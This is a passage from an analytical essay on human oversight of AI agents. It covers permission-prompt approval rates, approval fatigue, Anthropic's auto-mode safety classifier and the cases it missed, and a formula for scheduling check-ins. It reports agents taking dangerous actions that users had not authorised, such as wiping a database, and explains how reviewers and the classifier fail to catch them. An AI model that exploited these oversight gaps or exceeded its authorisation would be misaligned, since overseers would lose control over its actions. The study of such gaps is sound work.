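Developers who want check-ins don't necessarily read them carefully. Wu and colleagues asked how often developers approve seven types of agent action without close review. Overall, 64% often did so for at least one type. The figure was 61% among the 105 developers who carefully review most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't seem to be more careful when approving its actions. Some of those actions, such as reading a password file, leave no trace in the code.

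These figures may overstate the gap between what users want and what they do, because they count anyone who often approves even one type of action without close review. For individual types, the share who often did so ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. The 65% who wanted a check-in before critical changes are best compared with those who often approve changes to production settings without close review, who make up at most 36%. Since these shares add up to only 101%, the two groups could be almost entirely different people.

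Other results fit less well with the wish for caution. The 65 respondents who worked on safety-critical systems, where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm, approved six of the seven types of action without close review more often than other developers did. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported no such knowledge. That difference remained when the researchers accounted for how long and how often people had used agents.

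This may have innocent explanations. A safety-critical project still involves many harmless actions, and an engineer who builds medical devices may run the agent on an isolated copy of the software, where its commands can't affect patients. Colleagues may also check the work later. But if developers were relying on other protections, we would expect the most worried developers to use them more. Those with greater concerns removed sensitive details from their prompts more often, but they were no more likely to restrict the agent's access or use similar safeguards.

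Perhaps, less reassuringly, people with more at stake get more prompts and tire of them. The survey didn't cover how many prompts respondents saw or whether they had exempted trusted commands, so its results can't show whether this is true. Supervision does seem to be tiring. Although 83% said agents had reduced their workload, 63% found at least half of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding. Half said they sometimes approve code they don't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Respondents who found approval requests and other interruptions more demanding were more likely to say this. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, developers also described adjusting their oversight to time pressure as well as risk, and 30.8% of that paper's survey respondents reviewed changes step by step.

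Developers who inspect diffs, which show the exact lines a change adds or removes, less often approved four types of high-stakes action without close review: reading sensitive files, accessing personal data, changing production settings and running destructive commands. Careful people may be more likely both to inspect diffs and to review these actions closely. But Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives developers something concrete to examine, and an agent could offer a similar preview of what a command will change.

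These are people's own reports of their attention, not a test of it like the experiment with dangerous commands.

### Complex tasks are not the same as risky ones

Anthropic's sample of tool calls from its customers' agents gives an idea of how often high stakes arise. Claude judged that only 0.8% of the calls were irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. An agent that asked only before irreversible actions would stop about once in every 125 actions. Users would get the check-ins they seem to want most with few interruptions, provided the agent can recognise these actions. The rate would differ between agents, because long coding jobs with many small edits make up much of the sample. An agent that answers customers' emails would have to stop far more often. Some reversible mistakes are also expensive, such as a bad website update that loses a shop a day's sales before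 it is undone.

Claude also scored each action from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, and Anthropic averaged the scores over groups of similar actions. Here are some of the groups with the highest scores on one scale or the other:

| Group of actions | Risk | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Deploying fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
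| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Monitoring whether systems are running | 1.1 | 8.0 |

People seem to keep agents under closer control when more can go wrong, but these groups are extremes and can't establish a general pattern. Anthropic found few groups with both high risk and high autonomy, which we would expect even if risk and autonomy were unrelated. If one group in ten were high-risk and one in ten highly autonomous, only about one in a hundred would be both by chance. The riskiest group in the published list, planting hidden code to steal access keys, scored 6.0 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy, although many such actions were probably security tests.

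A human appeared to be involved in 73% of all tool calls. The share was 87% on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. These figures compare tasks by difficulty, so they don't show whether people supervise less when the stakes are higher. An agent can delete a customer database with one simple command, whereas writing a compiler takes many steps and may harm nobody if it fails. To learn how supervision changes with stakes, researchers would need to compare human involvement in risky and harmless actions of similar complexity. Even then, the result might reflect the choices of the companies that built the agents more than what users want.

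Ververs and colleagues came closer to separating the two in their 2026 survey. They described two coding tasks, both "serious but not highly critical", and asked whether developers would rather divide the work with the agent or collaborate closely throughout. For a familiar change that was easy to check, 34% of agent users preferred close collaboration. For a task in unfamiliar code or with subtle requirements, where mistakes wouldn't be obvious, 78% did. The stakes weren't perfectly equal, since an unnoticed mistake can do more damage, and the developer would also have to maintain the result of the harder task. Still, the difference suggests that people want to stay closer when they can't easily tell whether the agent is right, even if the task is no more critical.

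This can be consistent with lower human involvement in complex tasks because the two studies measure different things. A developer might spend longer planning a difficult task with the agent than they would spend with it on a simple one, then let it carry out 200 steps alone. Most of the tool calls would then have no human involved. The developer may also return at the end, since 86% of the agent users surveyed by Ververs and colleagues wanted a human to make the final judgement, mainly or entirely, that a change is ready to ship.

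### What would make developers grant more autonomy?

In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 175 developers described what would make them willing to give agents more autonomy. Of these, 66% wanted agents to be more reliable, but 59% asked for at least one of three other things: being able to see what the agent is doing and why (35%), limits on what it can do (34%), and ways to contain or undo its mistakes (19%).

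Some of these requests are for check-ins, such as approval checkpoints (from the answers about limits) and having the agent ask instead of guess (from the answers about seeing what the agent does). Others would make check-ins less necessary. One developer wanted to decide what the agent could access, modify, delete or deploy "without having to supervise every action". A fixed limit like this protects the live database even when the developer is too tired to read a prompt.

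Being able to undo a mistake lowers the stakes. In the payment task, a developer who could restore the test database in seconds would lose little by letting the agent wipe it without asking. They would still want the agent to ask about the rounding rule, because the agent can't learn from a backup how the company calculates its tax.

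## Does approving each action mean that the user has checked it?

A permission prompt can prevent a harmful action only if the user reads it before deciding. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and suggested that many users approve by reflex. This is often called approval fatigue, meaning that people see so many prompts that they stop paying close attention.

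Some users say they approve actions without checking them. *Let the Agent Do It?* surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission requests. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

Many users have also arranged to see fewer prompts. Anthropic found that 62% had at some point bypassed prompts altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and that 25% of interactive sessions started with prompts off. The 62% includes developers who gave up very little oversight, such as those who exempted only the command that runs their tests. The 25% is a share of sessions, so the share of users who work this way could be smaller. If one user in ten always worked without prompts and ran three times as many sessions as each of the other users, that group alone would produce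 the 25%.

### Why users reject more plans than commands

Claude Code users don't approve everything they see. They reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of its requests for single actions.

A plan gives users more to judge than a permission prompt does. In the payment task, the plan lists the rounding function, the two files that depend on it and the tests to run, while a permission prompt may show only one line of code. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares the approval screens of many agents and finds that plans and previews of edits give users the most information, while single-line commands, the most common in practice, give the least. Even a short command can be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run a setup script, which looks routine but allows any code in the script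 to run.

Plans are also rarer than commands, and an error in a plan affects all the work that follows. Some users see a plan because they switched to planning mode, so they are probably ready to read it.

But the gap between 39% and 3% doesn't measure attention alone. Suppose the developer likes the rounding plan but wants the agent to leave one file alone. To tell Claude what to change, the developer chooses "No, keep planning", according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. That choice presumably counts as a rejection, even though the developer agrees with most of the plan. Developers rarely have a similar reason to refuse a command that runs the tests.

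### Careful and careless users can have the same approval rate

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 30 deserve refusal. A careful developer reads them all and refuses those 30. A careless developer reads none of them and refuses 30 at random. Both approve 97% of requests, but the careless developer can expect to stop only

30 × 0.03 = 0.9

of the bad ones. So the first developer stops all 30 and the second stops about one.

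Changes in the approval rate are just as hard to interpret. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported a rate of 93% in March 2026. If the March and August figures are comparable, refusals fell from 7% to 3% between those months. Users may have become less careful, but the agent may also have made fewer bad requests. Neither post explains the difference.

Even a large improvement in how well people check might barely change the rate. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, had 80 volunteers approve or deny requests from an agent, using one of four versions of the prompt. People who saw a conventional prompt approved 55.0% of unsafe requests. Others saw the user's original instructions, the relevant earlier steps and a statement of what the action would do, and they approved 24.2%. If 3% of an agent's requests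 were unsafe, that improvement would lower the overall approval rate by only

3% × (55.0% − 24.2%) ≈ 0.9 percentage points.

To find out whether people check requests, researchers need to know which ones are bad.

### Most testers approved a dangerous command

Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers met this requirement by planting one clearly dangerous command in each tester's session. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic also tried the same commands on auto mode, which blocked 937 of them (89%). The published figures give the full breakdown:

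| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and auto mode would have stopped 943 (89.6%) of the dangerous commands, only six more than auto mode alone.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue could explain the drop, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start. Anthropic doesn't say how the research vendor chose when to show the command.

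Fatigue within the session also can't explain most of the failures. If every tester had been as alert as those who saw the command early, about 179 would have refused it instead of 143, and 874 would still have approved it. Some testers may already have had the habit of clicking "approve" from their everyday work. Others may not have recognised the danger, or may have assumed that nothing in a study could do real damage.

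### How far can we trust the 13.6%?

Having no project of their own to lose may have made the testers less careful than developers at work, but knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made them more careful. It is hard to say which effect was larger.

Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it published the experiment in the post that announced auto mode as the default. An outside vendor recorded the answers, but the post doesn't list the dangerous commands or explain who chose them. If the commands came from the categories that Anthropic designed auto mode to block, the 89% would overstate how well auto mode works. The post also doesn't report how often testers refused harmless commands. If they refused 13.6% of those too, they weren't distinguishing between safe and dangerous commands.

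People did much better in two other experiments. With the conventional prompt, the volunteers studied by Hossain and colleagues refused 45% of unsafe requests and 8% of harmless ones, so they could partly tell the two apart. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated agent through a day of emails, travel and purchases. Those who had to approve or block each of the 18 actions blocked 59.6% of the ones that went beyond their instructions and allowed 94.1% of the ones the task required.

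Bad requests made up half of the requests in the study by Hossain and colleagues and seven of the 18 in Yan's, whereas Anthropic's testers each saw one, in some cases after dozens of ordinary prompts. Participants in the first two studies also had only to review requests, while Anthropic's testers were trying to get coding work done. The requests differed too, and some people may have been happy to accept one of Yan's, which was to buy a $25 airport lounge pass that nobody had asked for.

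These differences prevent a direct comparison, but they suggest that people can judge an agent's requests when they expect problems and have little else to do. Developers at work usually see long runs of harmless prompts, which is closer to Anthropic's setup. So I take the 13.6% as a sign that approval in everyday work often involves little checking, not as an estimate of how many dangerous commands real developers would catch.

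Better prompts might help, but reading them takes time. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the median decision took 16 seconds with the conventional prompt and 33 seconds with the most informative one. People also refused 14% of harmless requests with the most informative prompt, compared with 8% with the conventional one. A developer who sees 100 prompts a day would spend almost half an hour more on them, and might start to skim the more informative prompts as well.

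### Auto mode asks the user last

In auto mode, a second AI model, called a classifier, reviews some of the agent's actions in place of the user. As Anthropic described the system in March 2026, the agent can read files and edit those in the project without a check, partly because developers can review the edits later. Most other actions, including shell commands, go to the classifier, which judges whether the action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve an action.

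If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. It may also ask the user for permission. Claude Code goes back to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session. Users can also write rules that always require a prompt for certain actions.

In the payment task, the classifier would review the command that wipes the test database and might block it, because the developer asked only for a fix to a failing test. The agent could then create a temporary database, or explain the problem and ask the developer. If it asked, the developer would see one important question instead of a prompt for each command.

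Anthropic's testers approved 800 of the 937 commands that auto mode blocked, but they saw those commands among ordinary prompts. People might read a question more carefully if it appeared only twice a week, but the experiment didn't test this.

Auto mode also makes mistakes. In tests that Anthropic published in March, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from employees' real work. It missed about nine (17%) of 52 real cases in which the agent had tried something dangerous that the user hadn't authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but mistook something the user had said for consent. Anthropic called the switch to auto mode "arguably a regression" for users who carefully approve each action. In its August post, Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

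### Adopters ship more, but they chose to adopt

Anthropic reports that auto mode users on Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests than others, and attributes this to fewer interruptions. That is plausible, since an agent that doesn't have to wait for approvals can finish sooner, and its user can do something else in the meantime.

But adopters were not a random group. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the feature as a research preview that developers had to switch on with a special command. Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* reported that Team plans also needed an administrator's approval at launch, when the feature ran only on newer models. Early adopters may therefore have been keener users, worked at companies that encouraged agents, or had better models.

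For example, suppose some developers ship ten pull requests a week and others ship six, whichever mode they use. If half of the developers who adopt auto mode are in the faster group, adopters average eight. If one in ten non-adopters is in the faster group, non-adopters average 6.4. Adopters then ship 25% more than non-adopters, even though auto mode has no effect on anyone's output.

The August change is a better test. Auto mode became the default on Team plans on 14 August but remained optional on Enterprise plans for several more weeks. If auto mode raises output, pull requests should have increased more on Team plans during that period. Companies on the two plans differ, but comparing changes over time would remove the constant differences.

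Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is also hard to interpret because users choose which mode to work in. Among sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode could be preventing harm, but people may also choose manual approval for their riskiest work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at Gusto who leaves auto mode and checks each tool call by hand when working on production infrastructure. An engineer at the robotics company Nuro uses auto mode for all his own coding, but reviews the agent's comments on colleagues' code before they go out. If many users do the same, manual sessions have more opportunities for serious harm, and their higher rate wouldn't show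 that manual approval is less safe for the same task.

### What a new default does to the logs

Auto mode has since reached many people who didn't choose it. In version 2.1.283 of Claude Code, Anthropic made it the starting mode for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions, which it had previously been only on certain plans. That version was out by 28 September, when *Claude Code Modes Compared* (Aleinikov, 2026) discussed it. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week in most Claude apps for people on Pro, Max and Team plans, so it will affect many people who don't write code.

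Vorwerck reports that Claude Code now works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the previous default. These interruptions seem to include permission prompts. As the blogger Vonk points out in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* (2026), a default also applies to people who never thought about it, so the increase doesn't show that users want fewer check-ins.

The change also alters who answers the remaining prompts. Suppose that, before August, one prompt in ten went to careful users who refused 10% of them, and the rest went to users who refused 2%. The overall refusal rate was

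0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 2% = 2.8%.

If only the careful users go back to manual approval, the refusal rate rises to 10%. People would seem to be checking more closely, even though each user would be as careful as before.

A product that learns from its users' clicks could make a similar mistake. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because people also approve when they are tired or in a hurry. A developer who has approved 50 commands in a row may want the agent to stop asking about similar commands, or may have stopped reading them.

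Some of the new logs will contain real choices. Users who had already set a different default may be asked once whether they want to switch to auto mode, and they keep their setting if they decline. Their answers would be better evidence of what people want than the total number of sessions in auto mode.

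## When does a check-in save more time than it costs?

A check-in saves time only if the user catches a mistake that the agent would otherwise have built on. Its value therefore depends on how often the agent makes mistakes, how much later work each mistake spoils, and how long the user takes to check. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, put these quantities into a formula and tested the resulting schedule of check-ins with 48 people.

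### How people deal with an agent's mistake

Zhou and colleagues first watched eight people use existing agents for five tasks, such as booking a hotel, filling an online cart with pizza ingredients and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Participants checked every step of the first task and only the final result of the other four. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end, but one said of checking every step, "I'd rather do it myself." Six said that even though they could take over at any time, they were unsure when to look.

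Participants mostly followed the same cycle. They checked whether the result was what they wanted. If it wasn't, they diagnosed the problem by going through the agent's steps from the beginning until they found the first mistake. They then corrected the agent, which redid the work from that step onwards. Of the 40 trials, 35 reached diagnosis and 33 reached correction. In two trials, participants downloaded the file and fixed a small error themselves. Later steps didn't depend on that error, so an earlier check-in would have saved little time.

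### A formula for placing the stops

The model covers tasks in which each step builds on the previous ones, so that one mistake makes everything after it wrong. It assumes that users who check the work always notice if something is wrong. Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step i, and the agent will next stop after step j. If all steps are alike, the expected time from there to the end of the task is

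T(i, j) = c + pʲ⁻ⁱ V(j) + Σ pᵐ⁻ⁱ⁻¹ (1 − p) [(m − i)d + f + (j − m + 1)r + V(m − 1)],

where the sum runs over every step m from i + 1 to j, and

- p is the probability that the agent gets a step right
- c is the time the user needs to check the work at a stop
- m is the step with the first mistake
- d is the time the user needs to inspect one step while looking for the mistake
- f is the time the user needs to explain the fix
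- r is the time the agent needs to redo one step
- V(j) is the expected time from step j to the end if all later stops are in the best places.

The user always spends c on the check. If there was no mistake, the task continues from step j. If the first mistake was in step m, the user inspects the steps up to m, explains the fix and waits while the agent redoes steps m to j. The redone steps could be wrong too, so the task continues from step m − 1, the last one known to be right.

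The formula leaves out the time the agent spends on its first attempt at each step, which is the same wherever the agent stops to check in. In the full model, the probabilities and times can differ from step to step.

A program places the stops by working backwards from the end of the task, where there is always a check. For each earlier step, it calculates T for every possible next stop and keeps the stop with the lowest T. The agent then follows these choices from one stop to the next, starting at the beginning of the task.

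### A task with 12 steps

Suppose the developer at the online shop asks an agent to move the checkout page to a new payment provider in 12 steps. The agent gets each step right 90% of the time and takes one minute per step. A check takes the developer one minute, inspecting a single step takes half a minute, and explaining a fix takes one minute.

The developer can expect 12 × 0.1 / 0.9 ≈ 1.3 mistakes, wherever the agent stops. The stops only change how much work has to be redone after each mistake. If the agent stops only at the end, a mistake in step 2 means redoing 11 steps. If it stops after every fourth step, the same mistake means redoing three. On average, a mistake means redoing 6.5 steps with a single stop at the end and 2.5 with a stop after every fourth step.

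The two additional stops therefore save 5.3 minutes of redoing. They also save 1.6 minutes of looking for mistakes, because the developer has fewer steps to search. The additional checks take two minutes, so the net saving is

5.3 + 1.6 − 2.0 = 4.9 minutes.

The table shows the expected time beyond the agent's 12-minute first attempt, with the lowest value in each column in bold. In the last column, the agent gets 90% of steps right, but each check takes three minutes. For simplicity, the calculation assumes that a mistake doesn't change where the later stops are.

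| The agent stops | 90% of steps right | 99% of steps right | 70% of steps right | Three-minute checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After every step | 16.7 min | 12.4 min | 30.0 min | 43.3 min |
| After every second step | 11.6 min | 6.5 min | **27.5 min** | 26.3 min |
| After every fourth step | **10.5 min** | 3.7 min | 30.9 min | 19.2 min |
| Halfway and at the end | 11.3 min | 2.9 min | 35.9 min | **18.0 min** |
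| Only at the end | 15.4 min | **2.4 min** | 51.6 min | 20.1 min |

An agent that gets 99% of steps right should stop for a check only at the end, whereas one that gets 70% right should stop after every second step. Checks that take longer should be less frequent. If each check took slightly more than five minutes, even the one halfway through the task would take more time than it saved.

When mistakes are fairly rare, the best number of steps between stops is roughly

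√(2c / ((1 − p)(d + r))).

In the original example this gives 3.7 steps, close to the best value in the table. Because of the square root, checks should come about half as often if they take four times as long or if the agent makes a quarter as many mistakes.

Whether check-ins remain useful as agents improve also depends on how long the tasks are. If the payment task had 120 steps and the agent got 99% of them right, checking only at the end would add about 102 minutes. Stopping to check after every 12 steps would reduce that to about 24 minutes.

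For coding, these figures probably exaggerate the value of stopping. A coding agent can find some of its own mistakes by running tests, and many mistakes don't spoil everything that follows. If the agent gives a function a bad name in step 2, it can rename it later without redoing the other steps.

Check-ins don't have to be evenly spaced. Zhou and colleagues simulated a 16-step task in which steps 6 to 9 succeeded 75% of the time and the others 90% or 95%. The program that scheduled the check-ins placed them closer together around the unreliable steps.

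They also suggest updating the estimate of p as the user finds mistakes or confirms that steps were right. For example, an agent might start with a record of nine successes and one failure. After 90 more successes, the estimate would rise from 90% to 99%, and the best schedule in the table would go from three stops to one. One participant described a similar approach to a new employee, whose intermediate work they would check until they trusted that person.

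### Most participants preferred stops along the way

To test the model, Zhou and colleagues built a simulated agent so they could control its speed and mistakes. The 48 participants, recruited from a university community, supervised it on online shopping (8 steps), image editing (12 steps) and the cooking game Overcooked (16 steps). They did each kind of task twice with different content, once with stops chosen by the model and once with a single check at the end.

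The additional stops reduced average completion time by 13.54%, from 265 to 229 seconds. Thirty-nine participants (81%) preferred them, seven preferred a single check at the end, and two had no preference.

The time saved depended on when the agent made its mistake. The additional stops reduced completion time by about 29% when the mistake came early and by about 2% when it came in the middle. When the mistake came late, they increased completion time by 4.5%. The model would predict this, because a late mistake leaves little work to redo.

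However, participants had to monitor the agent and repair its mistakes. They had no other work and were already looking at the screen, so the stops had little to interrupt, and most participants (77%) disagreed that the stops disrupted their flow. A stop would be much more disruptive for a developer who has to leave a meeting to answer. The 81% shows how people prefer to supervise when they have to, not how many would choose to be asked if they could do something else in the meantime.

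The 13.54% also seems to come only from runs with a mistake. Each participant did six such runs for the comparison and one run without a mistake. But at the success rates that the researchers assumed, about a third of runs would have no mistakes, and additional stops would only make those slower. If they added 4.5%, as they did when mistakes came late, the average saving would be roughly

2/3 × 13.5% − 1/3 × 4.5% ≈ 7.5%.

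This is only a rough correction. Some real runs would contain several mistakes, which would make early stops more valuable.

The simulated agent got 87.5% to 93% of steps right, a range based partly on test runs with agents that often failed at long tasks. More reliable agents would need fewer stops on tasks of the same length. The model also assumes people really check the work, but most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a clearly dangerous command.

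Participants' ideas about when to check didn't always match what would save time. They wanted more checks on important or difficult tasks, and one wanted only a final check when an agent was adding groceries to a cart. But real agents often failed at shopping tasks, and in the experiment the additional stops saved the most time on those tasks (17%).

### Waiting for the agent also takes attention

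The formula includes the minutes a user spends waiting for the agent to redo its work, but not how hard it is to do anything else while the agent is running. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular agent users at a large technology company about these waits. The users found it hard to predict how long the agent would take, and one said it could be five seconds or an hour. Ten often watched the agent to catch errors, but this felt like wasted time. Eleven switched to other work, and seven mentioned using their phones or social media.

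Users who switch to another task still give the agent some of their attention, because it might finish, get stuck or need an answer at any moment. One participant in a later experiment said, "your vigilance is everywhere." The possibility of a question can therefore take up attention even if the agent never asks one.

In that experiment, 16 employees built small web tools or made short videos with an agent. They did one task with the normal interface and another with Sidecar, a chat window next to the agent's. Sidecar pointed out decisions the agent had made on its own and suggested ideas to explore, without stopping the agent.

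| | Normal interface | With Sidecar |
|---|---|---|
| Median wait | 76 seconds | 72 seconds |
| Share of waiting time away from the agent's tab | 35% | 13% |
| Feeling that attention was fragmented (1 to 7) | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Mental demand (1 to 7) | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Six participants noticed unwanted decisions while the agent was still working. This gives users some of the benefit of an early check-in without making the agent wait. But participants found the task more mentally demanding. Some suggestions came too quickly or concerned steps too far ahead, and one participant felt caught in a loop of thinking about the next step.

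The experiment was small. Each participant had only one assigned task at a time, so the results might be different for someone who has urgent work of their own. Neither Pu and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues tested whether people find it easier to leave an agent alone if it tells them when it will next need them.

### Anthropic's agents spend most of each session waiting

Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that in Anthropic's October 2026 study of its own workforce, the agent spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person. The figure appears as 80% of "delays" in the article's summary line, but as a share of session time in the article itself. Hochstein also reads the study as showing that agents spend more time waiting than working.

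At that rate, an agent works for 12 minutes of a one-hour session and waits for 48. Doubling the agent's speed would end the session six minutes sooner, while halving the user's response time would end it 24 minutes sooner. Fewer check-ins would remove only part of the waiting, because some of the waiting agents have already finished their work.

Some users couldn't read everything their agents write even if they did nothing else. Hochstein reports the study's estimates of how long an employee would need to read a week of their agents' writing: 12 hours in marketing and communications, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research, where a week has only 168 hours. Much of this text may not be worth reading, but users need some way to find the parts that are.

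Agents also don't show which requests are urgent. One engineer compared them to children who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as they would for a bleeding finger. If agents reported whether they were stuck or could continue without an answer, users could help the stuck ones first.

Some employees have tried to solve this with more agents, including one that sorts requests from the others. Wilmers and colleagues use the term "meta-work" for building such tools and monitoring agents. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that meta-work rose from 10% to 22% of employees' interactive Claude sessions, so part of the time that agents save goes into managing them.

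### How many agents can one person answer?

Most people outside the AI companies still use one agent at a time. Johnston and colleagues counted how many agents each person had running at once during a week in June 2026. Agents counted as running at once if their turns were in different conversations and overlapped for more than 30 seconds. Their Codex data also show users requesting larger tasks.

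| Codex users | Never ran two agents at once | Ran five or more at once |
|---|---|---|
| Individual accounts | 63.9% | Not given |
| Organisational accounts | 67.4% | Not given |
| OpenAI staff | 10.7% | 28.6% |

Most outside users who ran agents in parallel never ran more than two at once. These figures describe each person's busiest moment of the week, so someone who ran five agents for one minute counts among the 28.6%.

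Running several agents makes waiting cheaper, because the user can work with one while another is busy. But it also means more questions. Suppose each agent works for ten minutes, asks a question and gets an answer that takes the user five minutes. Each agent then asks four questions an hour, and three agents need

3 × 4 × 5 = 60 minutes

of answers per hour. If the questions come at convenient times, the user can just keep up, but has no time for anything else.

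More agents wouldn't get any more done. The user can answer 12 questions an hour, and each answer leads to ten minutes of work, so the agents together do at most 120 minutes of work per hour. With three agents, each works for 40 minutes of the hour. With ten, each works for 12 minutes and is idle 80% of the time, as in Anthropic's study, even though the user never stops answering questions. A single agent could be idle just as much if its user spent most of the hour in a meeting.

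Asking fewer questions would help more than adding agents. If each agent worked for 20 minutes before asking, the same 12 answers would allow 240 minutes of work. The user could then keep five agents busy instead of three. This only helps if the agents don't spend the extra time on work they later have to redo.

Parallel work also changes where the stops should go. In the payment task, each minute the agent spends redoing a step counts as a minute of the developer's time because the developer is waiting, but it wouldn't count if the developer worked with another agent in the meantime. In that case, with one-minute checks, a single stop at the end would take about as much of the developer's time as stopping both halfway and at the end (6.7 minutes compared with 6.6). If switching between agents made each check take three minutes, the single stop would be better, at 11.4 minutes compared with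 13.3.

Someone with several agents might therefore reasonably want fewer check-ins from each. Each task may take longer but uses less of the user's time. In the model, the value of a check-in depends on whether the user cares more about getting a result quickly or having time for other work.

### Asking several questions together, or before starting

Part of the cost of answering a question is remembering what the agent was doing. Suppose that takes three of the five minutes and the answer itself takes two. Four separate questions take 20 minutes, but four questions asked together take only

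3 + 4 × 2 = 11 minutes.

With three agents, the user would spend 33 minutes an hour on questions instead of 60.

The disadvantage is that the agent has to wait or guess until it has collected all four questions. Guessing is fine for decisions that are easy to change, such as the wording of an error message. It is riskier for the shop's rounding rule, because the agent may base several other changes on a wrong guess. Redoing them could easily take longer than the nine minutes saved. The agent could also set the question aside and work on something that doesn't depend on the answer.

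Asking before the work starts avoids this problem. Zhou and colleagues argue that early mistakes often come from poorly communicated goals, and suggest plan approval as a remedy. Suppose a few questions at the start of the payment task would raise the share of steps the agent gets right from 90% to 95%. With the best schedule of evenly spaced stops, the additional time would fall from 10.5 to 6.5 minutes. The developer would save time overall if answering the questions took less than four minutes.

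But an agent often doesn't know what to ask at the start. In the earlier rounding example, it discovered the two possible rules only after reading the code. It would do better to read the relevant files first and ask its questions just before making changes, when there is nothing to redo.

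## What do people want from browser and research agents?

When a coding agent makes a mistake, the developer can usually restore an earlier version of the project. A browser agent, which clicks and types on websites for its user, may already have sent an email or paid for a non-refundable hotel room. A research agent, which searches for sources and writes a report, rarely does anything irreversible, but its mistakes can be harder to find. Johnston and colleagues call the output of software development "comparatively easy to verify", and a developer can at least run tests on code, which isn't possible with a report. *Research with AI Agents* (2026), a review of studies on literature searches, data analysis and similar work, concludes that agents save the most time when people can define the expected behaviour in advance and test for it automatically.

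These differences suggest that browser agents should stop before certain actions, and that research agents should find out early what the user wants or let the user check the result. There is much less evidence on whether users want this than there is for coding agents.

### Browser users rarely ask the agent to pay

Comet is a web browser with a built-in agent, made by the AI search company Perplexity. *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (2025), which Perplexity staff co-wrote, covers Comet's use on desktop computers between July and October 2025. The study used a model to classify all the agent requests of 100,000 randomly chosen users, counting only requests where the agent took control of the browser or acted in another app, such as a calendar.

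Productivity tasks, such as editing documents and managing accounts, made up 36% of requests. Learning and research made up 21%, media 16% and shopping 10%. Programming made up less than 4%, so most of this work differs from the work in the coding logs.

Many requests covered the steps before a purchase or message but not the purchase or message itself:

| Type of request | Included an earlier step | Included the final step |
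|---|---|---|
| Flights and transport | Search: 93% | Book: 9.5% |
| Lodging | Search: 93% | Book: 5.5% |
| Restaurants | Search: 74% | Book: 25% |
| Goods | Search: 72% | Buy: 5% at most |
| Email | Write or edit: 33% | Send: 9.6% |

Purchases and bookings appeared in at most 1.1% of all requests. Up to 3.1% asked the agent to send a message of some kind, and 2.3% asked it to complete job applications. So when users did hand over a final step, it more often meant contacting somebody than spending money. (These are shares of requests, so they aren't comparable with the 0.8% of single tool calls that Anthropic classed as irreversible.)

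Users may have wanted to take the last step themselves, as many respondents to Wheeler and colleagues' survey said they did. The restaurant figure fits this explanation, since cancelling a table is usually free. But people who look at flights often don't book one straight away, with or without an agent.

Comet's design may also have discouraged some requests. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of features of AI agents on the market, reports that Comet runs on its own once the user has started it, whereas OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent asks for approval before sensitive operations. Comet users who wanted the final say on a purchase might have had to leave it out of their request. The Comet study classified what people asked for, so it can't show how often they would have welcomed a confirmation.

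### Apple's participants wanted a stop before the final click

Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied this wish more directly in *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents*. The researchers, most of them at Apple, recruited 20 of the company's employees. Participants typed commands to a browser agent and watched it work, but the agent was actually a researcher in another room using a mouse and keyboard.

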